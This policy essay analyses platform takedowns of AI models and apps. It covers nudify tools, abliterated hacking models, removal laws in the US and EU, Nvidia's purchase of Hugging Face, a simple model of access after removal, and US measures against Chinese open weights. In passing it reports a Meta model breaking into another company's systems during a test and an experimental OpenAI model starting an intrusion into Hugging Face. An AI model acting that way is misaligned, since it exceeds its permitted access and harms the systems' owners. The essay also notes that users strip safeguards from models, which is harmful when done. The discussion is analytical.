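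Hugging Face could remove models whose makers promote them for crimes such as ransomware, search for similar models, and publish a reason for each removal. Testers and researchers would still have general abliterated models and the official releases, which would meet much of defenders' need. This would deter some beginners and bring the company's practice into line with its own policy. It would do little to stop a competent attacker, who can start from the official GLM-5.3. Hugging Face could reduce that risk only by refusing to host some official releases, which raises the wider dispute over whether to restrict open weights at all.

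## Who can compel or challenge a removal

In most cases so far, the platform could probably have kept the model or app available without breaking the law. The main exceptions were copyright notices, such as Meta's over LLaMA, and San Francisco's request to Apple, which carried the threat of a lawsuit. Since 2025, legislators have given outsiders more ways to force a removal, but most of the new duties concern images or services that make them, and few clearly apply to a model hub that only stores weights.

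| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates | Does it reach a hub that only stores weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Platform duties in force since May 19, 2026 | Intimate images published without consent | Pictures on its pages, but not the model files |
| AB 621 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Services that make sexual deepfakes, and their suppliers | Probably not |
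| HF 1606 (Minnesota) | Took effect on August 1, 2026; on hold since October 2 | Access to software that undresses people | Possibly |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Fully in force since February 2024 | How platforms handle illegal material and their own removals | Yes, but it sets procedures and doesn't ban any model |
| Ban on nudify systems (EU) | Adopted in 2026 | AI systems | Probably not |
| Ban on distributing nudify tools (UK) | Passed, but not yet in force in June 2026 | Distribution of the tools | Unclear |

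### Duties about images

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes two main changes, according to *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. First, it is now a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake, with exceptions such as matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor. Second, platforms must give people a way to report such an image, remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

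The platform duties apply to websites and apps that primarily offer a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, videos, images, games and audio files. Civitai clearly fits this definition because its users constantly post pictures. It is less clear whether Hugging Face and GitHub do, because their users mostly upload models and code, though the act's list of examples is not exhaustive.

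Even a hub that accepts these duties only has to remove images. In the Larkspur example, the woman could make the hub delete a nude sample picture from the adapter's gallery within two days, but the adapter could stay up.

On GitHub, the same request could have a larger effect because staff act on whole repositories. One picture in a folder of examples might lead them to disable the project, and forks might also contain copies of the picture.

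The Take It Down Act gives uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, whereas copyright law lets them file a counter-notice. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith but exposes them to penalties for leaving unlawful ones up, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". That objection is strongest for social media, where false reports could remove journalism or satire. On a model hub, a false report would probably remove a few sample pictures. On GitHub, it would probably take down a project, whose owner could then delete the picture and ask for the rest to be restored.

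The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. According to the FTC (2026), its chairman wrote to large companies, including Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, shortly before enforcement began.

The FTC also warned 12 companies that run nudify tools, alleging that they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their sites. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. To make this argument, the FTC had to treat a nudify site as a platform covered by the act, which works well enough if the site has a public gallery. But if a site shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim will rarely know the picture exists and could hardly identify it in a request. Such a company could satisfy the agency on this point by adding a complaints form, and still sell fake nudes.

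### Duties about tools

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) extends liability further up the supply chain by letting the person shown in a fake sexual image sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, making and publishing it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists the bill as in force since January 1, 2026.

The bill defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create deepfake pornography. A victim or a public prosecutor can send evidence to a company whose services keep one running. If the company has not stopped providing those services within 30 days, the courts presume that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. A victim can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving a financial loss, or up to $250,000 if there was malice. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation,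 or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. A deepfake service cannot use a notice telling users to get consent as a defense.

The 30-day procedure suits the web hosts, registrars and login providers behind nudify websites. It also suits a Space built to undress people, because the Space runs on Hugging Face's servers. It fits general photo editors and face-swapping apps badly, because undressing people is not their primary purpose, even if they do it on request. It also fits stored adapters badly, because an adapter is not a service and an app that has already downloaded a model no longer needs the hub. The woman in the Larkspur example could therefore use AB 621 against the phone app's suppliers if the app exists mainly to make sexual pictures, but probably not against the hub for hosting the adapter.

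Minnesota tried to ban nudification technology, which MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, the owner of a website or program must not let users "access, download or use" it to nudify a picture, or nudify one for them. Advertising such a service is also illegal. Victims can sue, and penalties run up to $500,000 per violation.

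The law has an exemption for technical skill, which the Minnesota House's *H. F. No. 1606* defines as a substantial use of a person's own technological or artistic skill and judgement in shaping the result. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), written by legislative staff, describes the same exemption. The exemption presumably protects conventional photo-editing software, which a skilled artist could always use to paint a fake nude.

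Because the Minnesota ban covers downloads, it comes closer to covering model hubs than the other American laws do. A hub could argue that its users only download a file from it and undress people on their own computers. It could also claim the exemption for tools that require skill, since installing a base model, adding an adapter and adjusting the settings might take enough skill to qualify. That second argument weakens as the software gets easier to use, and it would not help with a Space, where a visitor types one sentence.

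xAI, the maker of Grok, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists its arguments, which are that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful speech. xAI's complaint also describes a rule of strict liability, under which a company is liable whenever a user succeeds, whatever the company knew or intended. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the US Justice Department filed a statement in August. Despite the headline, the department took no side on whether to block the law. It argued that the state had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

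On September 4 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota had defended the ban as a response to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like xAI's. xAI pointed to its protections and its lawsuits against users who bypassed them.

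In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps and Grok's conduct but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. The law's strict liability looks like a mistake. If one user in a million gets past a decent filter, the company is as liable as a site that advertises undressing, so its safest course is to stop users from editing any photos of people. A duty to run a working filter, like the one Daffalla and colleagues recommended for face-swapping apps, would be easier to defend in court and would still have covered most of the apps they tested.

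The EU and Britain have also legislated against tools. The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which prohibits selling, supplying or using certain AI systems. Weights alone are not a system under that act because they need other parts, such as an interface, so the ban fits an app or a Space better than a file on a hub. Britain's law targets distribution, which is what a hub does, but a court would still have to accept that an adapter trained on a woman's face is a nudify tool.

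### Immunity for hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects American platforms from lawsuits whether they keep or delete a model that a user uploaded. Courts cannot treat a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and the law also protects a host that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable.

Section 230's immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. This is one reason Meta could use copyright notices against copies of LLaMA, whereas women whose photos people ran through DeepNude had to rely on GitHub's own rules. Congress can also add a duty, as it did for intimate images, but a state cannot impose liability that conflicts with Section 230. California's AB 621 therefore exempts conduct that Section 230 protects.

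How far that exception undercuts the Californian law depends on what the company does:

- A hub that stores a user's adapter has the strongest claim to immunity. Since a 1997 appeals court ruling in a case against AOL, courts have generally held that a host keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about harmful material. That is awkward for a law that relies on giving notice.
- A company that rents servers to a nudify business, or provides its login button, can make the same claim. A prosecutor could answer that the case is about supplying a business and doesn't treat the company as a publisher.
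- A company that runs the model itself has the weakest claim, because its machines produce a picture that did not exist before. The user did supply the photo and the request, however, and courts have not settled who provides the result.

xAI is in the last position with Grok, which may be why its case against Minnesota rests on free speech. Hugging Face would be in a mixed position with Spaces, since a user writes the program and the company's servers usually run it.

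European hosts have weaker protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it does know, and anyone can send it a notice. The act covers services that store information for their users, including hubs that store only weights. But a model is illegal only if another European or national law makes it so. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* described model hubs as falling "through the cracks" of both platform regulation and AI regulation, and for weights that is still nearly true. A French official's referral of the undressing Spaces to the European Commission has a firmer basis, because the new ban covers systems that people use.

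The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that has included Apple's App Store and Google Play since 2023. These platforms must assess each year how their services contribute to serious risks, such as harm to minors, take steps to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can also ask why a store's search and advertising led people to nudify apps, which is a better way to deal with them than requesting the removal of eight.

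### What an uploader can demand

An uploader whose model is removed usually has fewer rights than the person who complained about it. The First Amendment, on which xAI relies against Minnesota, does not bind platforms because they are private companies. The uploader has also accepted terms that leave the decision to the platform. Under its *Acceptable Use Policies*, GitHub keeps "full discretion" to remove content or close accounts that break its rules, and interprets those rules in favour of protecting users as a whole.

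Some of those rules are broad enough to cover almost any disputed model. GitHub bans content that infringes a person's right of publicity, which could include an adapter that reproduces an actor's face. It also bans false or deceptive information likely to harm the public interest, including elections. This ban partly makes up for GitHub's removal of disinformation from its deepfake rule, but it covers deceptive content on the site and may not cover tools for making it. The malware rule is more lenient toward uploaders because it exempts code with a dual-use purpose that existed before the abuse.

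An owner who disagrees with a removal can use GitHub's appeal form to ask for reinstatement. Apple and Google also take appeals from app developers. These procedures are useful for correcting factual errors by staff, such as mistaking a deepfake detector for a deepfake generator, but less useful for challenging a rule as unfair, because the company that wrote the rule also judges the appeal.

The DSA gives uploaders in the EU more rights. A host must tell them why it removed or restricted their content, including whether it relied on the law or its own terms, and how they can object. Larger platforms must handle complaints free of charge and cannot leave the decision entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, the option Hugging Face's policy mentions. The body's decision does not bind the platform, so an uploader who wins might still not get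 the model back.

Under the same act, Hugging Face's staff would have had to tell Kilcher which of their terms justified blocking GPT-4chan, and GitHub would have had to explain to Temmingh why his list of research tools disappeared. But these rights belong to the uploader, so the public would still not have learned why Hugging Face removed one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and kept another.

Published records of removals are especially poor for models. GitHub is the most open, but its yearly totals count repositories and don't show how many contained or ran a model. Hugging Face's index of takedown requests contains much less information. Most removal counts for Civitai and the app stores come from outsiders who checked which pages had disappeared.

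Hubs could publish better reports without naming victims or pointing readers to surviving copies. They could list the number of models removed under each rule, who raised each case (a user, staff, a government or a rights holder), and how many decisions they reversed on appeal. Outsiders could then check whether Hugging Face treats complaints about heads of state differently from complaints by private women.

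### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which exercises this discretion over open models, may soon have a new owner. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy the company for about $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Users will also be able to choose their cloud provider and will not have to use Nvidia's chips.

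Critics of Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face mainly worry about competition. Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's last funding round, and the site helps developers run models on these rivals' chips. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a Forrester analyst who expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are gaining popularity weeks before the trade press does. Nvidia could use this information to design its next chips.

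The US Justice Department has been asking whether Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The questions are part of a wider inquiry, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's acquisitions and its treatment of customers. The department has also looked at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software manages work on supercomputers. Nvidia made a similar promise of continued open access when it bought SchedMD. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

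The purchase also creates a conflict of interest over removals. Huang recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. These help Nvidia because people who download a model need chips to run it, so the company has a commercial reason to be lenient with popular models, including the abliterated ones. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the site, with more than 500, so its staff would be judging competitors' models under rules that also apply to Nvidia's.

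A rich owner has more to lose from scandal, though, and can afford more moderators. Hugging Face's failures with celebrity adapters and undressing Spaces look more like neglect than a deliberate favour to anyone, and money could help with that. Huang mentioned safety among the things Nvidia could improve, but his promises concern openness and choice of hardware, not who will decide removals, publish reasons or hear appeals.

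The deal also would not by itself bring Hugging Face under the strictest European duties. Huang says it has more than 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well short of the threshold of 45 million a month in the EU, depending on how many people visit without an account. A regulator that wanted Hugging Face to offer independent appeals might have its best chance while the deal still needs approval. However, competition authorities usually ask for conditions on prices and access, and seldom on moderation.

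### Private decisions and legal orders

A private company can remove a tool worldwide within hours. Legislation takes longer, and courts can block it. Platforms had a year to prepare for the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal requirement, and the appeals court stopped Minnesota's ban two months after it took effect. A state or national order may also leave the same tool available in other states or countries.

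xAI could put its objections to two courts within ten weeks, and the judge who ruled against it had to publish reasons. The people who uploaded the singing Xi models could object only in a discussion thread. A German or American court would probably not have ordered those removals on the ground that the songs were political.

Platforms also remove material under informal pressure, whether from payment processors, as with Civitai's ban, or from senators and city officials who write to them. None of these parties has to prove that the material is illegal. The platform then presents the removal as its own decision, so the uploader has no order to challenge. Section 230 adds to the problem because it protects a company from its users' lawsuits just as well when the request it gave in to was a bad one.

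If staff wrongly remove a tool that advertises undressing women, the owner loses little that deserves protection, so quick private decisions are reasonable. Mistakes do much more harm when they affect political satire, security research or a general image model with millions of users. In those cases, the owner should get a written reason and a chance to appeal to someone outside the company before the removal becomes permanent, though staff should still be able to suspend the model in the meantime.

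The DSA comes closest to this arrangement, since the platform decides first and has to explain itself afterwards. However, the dispute bodies cannot compel a platform to follow their decisions, and an uploader in India or Brazil may have no right to use them. Hugging Face could extend the same treatment to every user with modest extra work, because it already has to write reasons for Europeans. It could also agree in advance to follow the dispute bodies' decisions on models, which would give uploaders some protection regardless of who owns the company.

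## How much control platforms have over open-weight release

GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai can each delete a model or project from their own sites in minutes. Whether this reduces use depends on how many people got it from that site and how many find it elsewhere. Both numbers have varied widely across the cases since 2019.

### The cases side by side

| What the platform removed | Who pressed for it | How similar items fared | How soon copies or substitutes appeared |
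|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude copies, GitHub, 2019 | Journalists | Other deepfake code stayed | Some copies were on the site in 2024 |
| GPT-4chan, Hugging Face, 2022 | AI researchers | The base model, GPT-J, stayed | Before the block became permanent |
| LLaMA download projects, GitHub, 2023 | Meta | GitHub disabled all 403 copies in the network | The torrent came before Meta's notices |
| Xi Jinping's singing voice, Hugging Face, 2023 | Author of the voice software | Joe Biden voices stayed | A similar model was up a year later |
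| DeepFaceLab, GitHub, 2024 | GitHub itself, after a campaign by NCOSE | Another popular face-swapping project stayed | On GitHub in April 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face, 2024 | Runway, the uploader | Modified versions stayed | Within nine days |
| Models of real people, Civitai, 2025 | Payment companies | One rule for everyone, though software misses unknown faces | Copying began before the deletions |
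| Adapters for sexual fakes, Hugging Face, 2025–26 | Journalists | Other uploads by the same users stayed | A different user had a new set up by June 2026 |
| Nudify apps, Apple and Google, 2026 | Researchers, journalists, San Francisco | Apple removed a larger share than Google; Grok got a warning | Testers found more apps three months later, and again in October |
| GLM-5.3 version for hacking, Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown | A ransomware model stayed | Substitutes never left |

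Outsiders prompted most of these removals, and the platforms' own staff rarely searched for harmful models or tools. GitHub is a partial exception because it contacted DeepFaceLab's developer itself, but only after a campaign group had pressed it for a year.

Platforms probably treated these cases unevenly because staff dealt with the item in front of them and did not search for others like it, which would account for the Biden voices and the ransomware model. The exceptions were LLaMA, where GitHub disabled 403 repositories, and Civitai, which deleted about 50,000 models. Those removals happened because staff could apply the rule in bulk and somebody with power over the platform was insisting. Meta could invoke copyright law, and the payment companies could stop Civitai's income. Nobody with similar power pressed Hugging Face on behalf of the women depicted in the adapters it hosted.

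Copies of GPT-4chan, LLaMA and Civitai's models already existed elsewhere before the removals took full effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also became available again, but this was hardly evasion because no rule forbade it.

### A simple model of access

Suppose a platform carried a share *s* of all access to a tool, and a fraction *r* of its users find or make another copy after the removal. People who got the tool elsewhere, a share of 1 − *s*, notice nothing. Of the platform's own users, *s* × *r* come back by another route. Adding the two gives:

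access left = (1 − *s*) + *sr* = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical case where the platform carried 90% of access (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of its users find another copy (*r* = 0.3), removal leaves 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, of the original access. If 95% of them find one, it leaves 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 95.5%. The same removal can therefore be very effective or nearly useless, depending on how many users find another copy.

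A platform that provides only a small share of access to a model can't reduce access much by removing the model, even if none of the platform's users find another copy. With *s* = 0.2, at least 80% of access remains. GitHub was probably in that position with LLaMA, because people could get the weights from the torrent and GitHub mostly held the tools for downloading them.

Nobody has measured *r* for an AI model. The nearest evidence concerns finished images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three websites after the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025 and the abuse site MrDeepFakes closed a week later. They compared each site's deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had tracked the deepfake section until then. The gap that opened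 afterwards is their estimate of the effect. Weekly posts exceeded the control's by about 740 in one site's deepfake section, about 100 in an AI section on the second site, and about 3,300 on a 4chan board where people mostly ask for fakes.

Users leaving MrDeepFakes cannot explain all of that growth. The 4chan gap alone adds up to some 76,000 posts over 23 weeks, while MrDeepFakes collected about 49,000 in total (the counts differ somewhat in what they include). Better AI tools probably explain much of the growth, since they would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not posting of ordinary pornography. The rise on the first site also began in March, before either event. The study is good evidence that closing the largest site did not reduce overall activity, but weak evidence about how many of its users moved.

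### Casual users and skilled attackers

Casual users want quick, free results, and some give up at each extra step, such as finding the right forum or installing software. Skilled attackers expect to earn money from the tool, know where to ask, and can often rebuild it. So *r* is low for casual users and high for skilled attackers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use a tool and the platform carried 90% of access for both groups.

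| | Casual users | Skilled users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Fraction who find another copy (*r*) | 0.3 | 0.95 | |
| Still have the tool | about 350 | about 48 | about 400 |

The removal cuts the number of users by 60%. If everybody does about the same amount of harm, harm also falls by 60%. But if the 50 skilled users do 90% of the harm, about 90% of it remains, because nearly all of them still have the tool.

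Nudify tools are closer to the first case. A teenager with no skill can do serious harm by undressing one classmate, so it is worth stopping him even if experts carry on. Cyberattack models have so far been closer to the second, since the people who could do the most damage with GLM-5.3 are also the best able to find it, pay for a machine to run it and remove its safeguards. That may change if models can carry out more of an attack by themselves, because casual users could then do more harm and removing hacking tools would achieve more.

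### People who make fake nudes for others

The comparison overstates how well nudify removals work, because a casual user who loses his app can ask somebody else to make the picture. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people make such requests. Over 41 days in early 2026 they collected 80,366 posts and used automated detectors to find 24,105 sexual fakes.

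They identified 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for people who were not celebrities, and found matching replies to 23% of the requests. That is probably an undercount because they used face recognition to match requests to replies. Even so, asking strangers seems much less reliable than using an app that produces a result every time.

Sixty-one users who posted under a name and had each made at least five fakes produced 21% of the total. One of them made 780. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others, advising on hardware, how to word requests and how to train adapters. Their threads drew more requests, and some of these users demanded the victim's name and her relationship to the requester. Removing a tool from a hub has little effect on these people, and their teaching makes some casual users skilled, which raises *r* over time. Most posts on the board were anonymous, though, so the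 most active users' true share could be higher or lower.

Cui and colleagues also followed the links that users shared. Of 1,451 models that their publishers openly described as sexual, 98.7% were on a single archive that keeps models other sites have removed. Nearly all of the archive's models first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had disappeared from those sites at least once but could still be downloaded.

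The 63% describes files, so it isn't an estimate of *r*, which describes people. It also leaves out models that vanished for good, because the researchers counted only links that worked. It does show that deletion often fails to destroy a model, and that this community relies heavily on one archive. Hugging Face stored many of the files behind the archive that Wang and colleagues examined, so it could probably still cut off much of the supply.

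The same study's findings show that removing adapters can prevent only some fakes. Almost all the adapters of specific people shared on the board depicted female celebrities, but 56% of the fakes showed people who weren't celebrities. To fake a private person, makers need only one photograph and a general model, and no hub is going to delete every general model.

### What raises and lowers the two numbers

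File size strongly affects how much control a platform has over a release. A model with 753 billion parameters takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, whereas an adapter is often around 200 megabytes. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the adapter downloads in 16 seconds and the large model in about 17 hours. At 200 megabytes each, all 5,000 copies of Civitai models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Few volunteers can afford to serve a 750-gigabyte file to thousands of strangers, so access to large models depends more on hubs. Users can shrink these models by rounding the parameters, which somewhat reduces quality.

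Hardware requirements also affect how much control platforms have. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open models need special machines while others run on a personal device. Among tools for fake nudes, Cui and colleagues put the graphics memory needed at 8 gigabytes for a common image model and 24 for a common video model, which is more than many home computers have. People without the hardware have to rent it or use somebody else's service, which gives a cloud provider or website some control too.

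Search affects *r* more than storage does, as the copies named "Test model" showed. If a hub hides a file from search and recommendations, the file may lose most of its casual users even without being deleted.

Other hubs limit *s*. Alibaba's Chinese hub, ModelScope, carries many of the same Chinese models as Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted GLM-5.3, a company in Europe might only have to change a few lines of code to download it from ModelScope. Torrents have no owner to complain to, but they work only while people keep sharing the file, so they suit famous models better than obscure ones.

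Timing may matter most, because there are no other copies to find before someone publishes the weights. Once people have downloaded them, no developer can switch them off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a contrasting case. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

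Even after a model is published, a platform can choose a better time to cut off access. Civitai, for example, could have stopped all downloads when it made its announcement instead of giving notice, and let uploaders retrieve only their own files.

### Gates and checks before publication

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* treats gating and licensing as useful but limited ways for hubs to moderate models. A gate can deter casual users and record who downloads the file, but a single leak was enough to make Meta's gate on LLaMA ineffective.

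Advocates of open weights have a different objection. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that identity checks on downloads would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about domestic misuse. That is right for general models, which students, small firms and people in poorer countries use because they don't need anyone's approval. It is less persuasive for models altered for hacking. For that small class, a hub could run the checks itself and ask professional security testers to show who employs them. Some copies would leak, but a teenager curious about ransomware could not pass the check.

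Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, since deletion often fails. They repeat suggestions from Hawkins and colleagues, such as analysing a model's description and other metadata, adding watermarks that trace a picture to the account that published the model, and banning uploaders.

Checks on uploads may fail because uploaders can hide what they are doing. App review missed many undressing apps, and Hugging Face has far fewer reviewers than Apple or Google. A simple check would still catch the adapters whose purpose was clear from their file names. To deal with blank pages, Hugging Face could keep each image adapter private until its uploader describes it and provides sample pictures, which would take an honest user a few minutes. Some people would lie, but a false description would give staff a clear reason to close the account.

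A bigger question is whether a government should examine the most capable language models before release. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He finds this absurd in the case of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the review would presumably not cover.

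Critics reply that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, but this is a weak answer because the company that runs a closed model can notice and cut them off. A better answer is that examiners can remove the safeguards themselves before release and measure what the model can then do, so the developer knows what it would be giving to everyone.

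A hub could not prevent an open-weight release alone. If Hugging Face refused a dangerous model, its developer could publish it on ModelScope the same afternoon. The developer's own decision, or a law that binds the developer, has far more effect on whether the weights are released.

### Known files and shared lists

Comparing hashes would let a hub find exact copies of files it has already banned. GitHub's argument against such filters, that programmers copy code innocently, hardly applies to a file of several hundred million numbers, because two people do not produce the same one by accident.

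Changing a single weight gives a file a new hash, so uploaders could evade hash matching. If they did, a hub could compare the weights themselves, because a slightly altered copy is still almost identical to the original. Adapters are small enough that this would take little computing power.

Cui and colleagues argue that moderation on any one platform is insufficient, so the next step would be a blocklist shared by hubs, code hosts and cloud providers. Technology companies already share hashes of known child abuse images in this way. Such a list would have let Hugging Face recognise Civitai's deleted models when they were uploaded, and lowered *r* for everyone who relied on the copies.

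A shared list of banned models would spread a mistake as fast as a correct decision. If one had existed in 2023, the model of Xi Jinping's singing voice, which was removed under a doubtful licence clause, might have been removed from every hub. A shared list would also give governments a single place to apply pressure. These are good reasons to keep it narrow. It could be limited to adapters for sexual images of real people and models for child abuse material, with a reason given for each entry, and each company could decide for itself whether to act on it. A successful appeal would have to remove the entry everywhere. An archive that exists to keep banned models would never join, but the companies that store its files might.

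### Rules for hosted models

A filter on a hosted model applies to every request sent to the host, even if others have copies of the weights. Some people who dislike restrictions on open weights support this approach. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which also calls for abandoning export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

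Open-weight advocates still have reason to worry that a strict rule could burden a student's demonstration as heavily as a commercial service, and might push developers towards the few large companies that can afford compliance. Placing the duty on the company that owns the servers, and only for tools open to the public, would address most of these concerns.

A second weakness is that users can go to a dedicated undressing site, so *r* may be high for a browser tool even among people with no technical skill. Filters on Hugging Face's Spaces would therefore be much more effective if registrars and delivery companies acted against those sites at the same time.

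### The American dispute over Chinese open weights

In 2026 the United States considered using platforms to restrict Chinese AI models as a category. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16. Four days later, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials were again considering a ban. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report, describes milder options such as purchasing limits and security warnings.

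| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Effect on weights already online |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Ordered in December 2025 | None for the public |
| Blacklisting DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | A government panel approved it; the administration held off | Probably little |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration in the summer | Large, on American hubs and clouds |
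| Limits on Chinese firms' remote use of American chips | In force since November 16 | None |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | Recommended by two House committees | None for the public |

The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhipu is already on the list, yet its GLM-5.3 model is on Hugging Face and in Amazon's catalogue. This suggests that a listing does not effectively block American access to a lab's technology, contrary to ChinaTechNews's description. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the department had not listed any company over the copying of American models.

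*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the chip rule now requires data centres abroad to identify the Chinese and other restricted customers who use their American chips. The rule could slow the training of future models, but it can't affect a model file that is already public.

Platforms would become the main means of controlling open-weight release only if hosts were liable for the models they carry. MacCarthy makes the best case for something like this. He wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, whatever country they come from, and argues that the ban would reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. People who still wanted a banned model would have to get it underground, as they do with stolen credit cards. He points out that criminals also ignore bans on guns and child abuse images, and governments still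 enforce those bans.

MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's reply that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors would download the weights abroad. In the access model, *r* is close to zero for law-abiding companies, which would obey the ban, and close to one for a criminal gang. Most people stopped by the removal of a nudify tool would have used it to do harm, whereas most people stopped by a ban on a general language model would have used it for things like writing software or answering customers' emails. A ban on a capable general model would therefore block many legitimate uses and do little to stop skilled attackers, so it makes sense only if the model would let large numbers of unskilled people do something catastrophic.

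Supporters of restrictions can now cite real attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on November 20 describing breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source security testing tool with a DeepSeek model. These attacks are stronger evidence of harm than laboratory scores. But security testing tools and general language models both have ordinary uses, so a hub that judged them by their purpose would have kept both.

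The law may also limit restrictions on open-weight release. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts have usually expected licensing systems to decide quickly and allow an appeal to a judge, a standard most private removals since 2019 would fail.

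Industry responded within days of the July reports. NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asked the government to address specific abuses with targeted rules. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers and quotes the letter's argument that closed models are not inherently safe, because others can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. The intrusion into Hugging Face that July, which began with an experimental OpenAI model, supports this argument. It follows that a rule for one kind of model should also cover the other, but not that open models are safer.

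The signers had commercial interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted this of the first group, none of which sold access to its own closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Jensen Huang used his first post on X to promote the letter. According to Tang, he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, so a successor will have to keep his promises about Hugging Face's openness.

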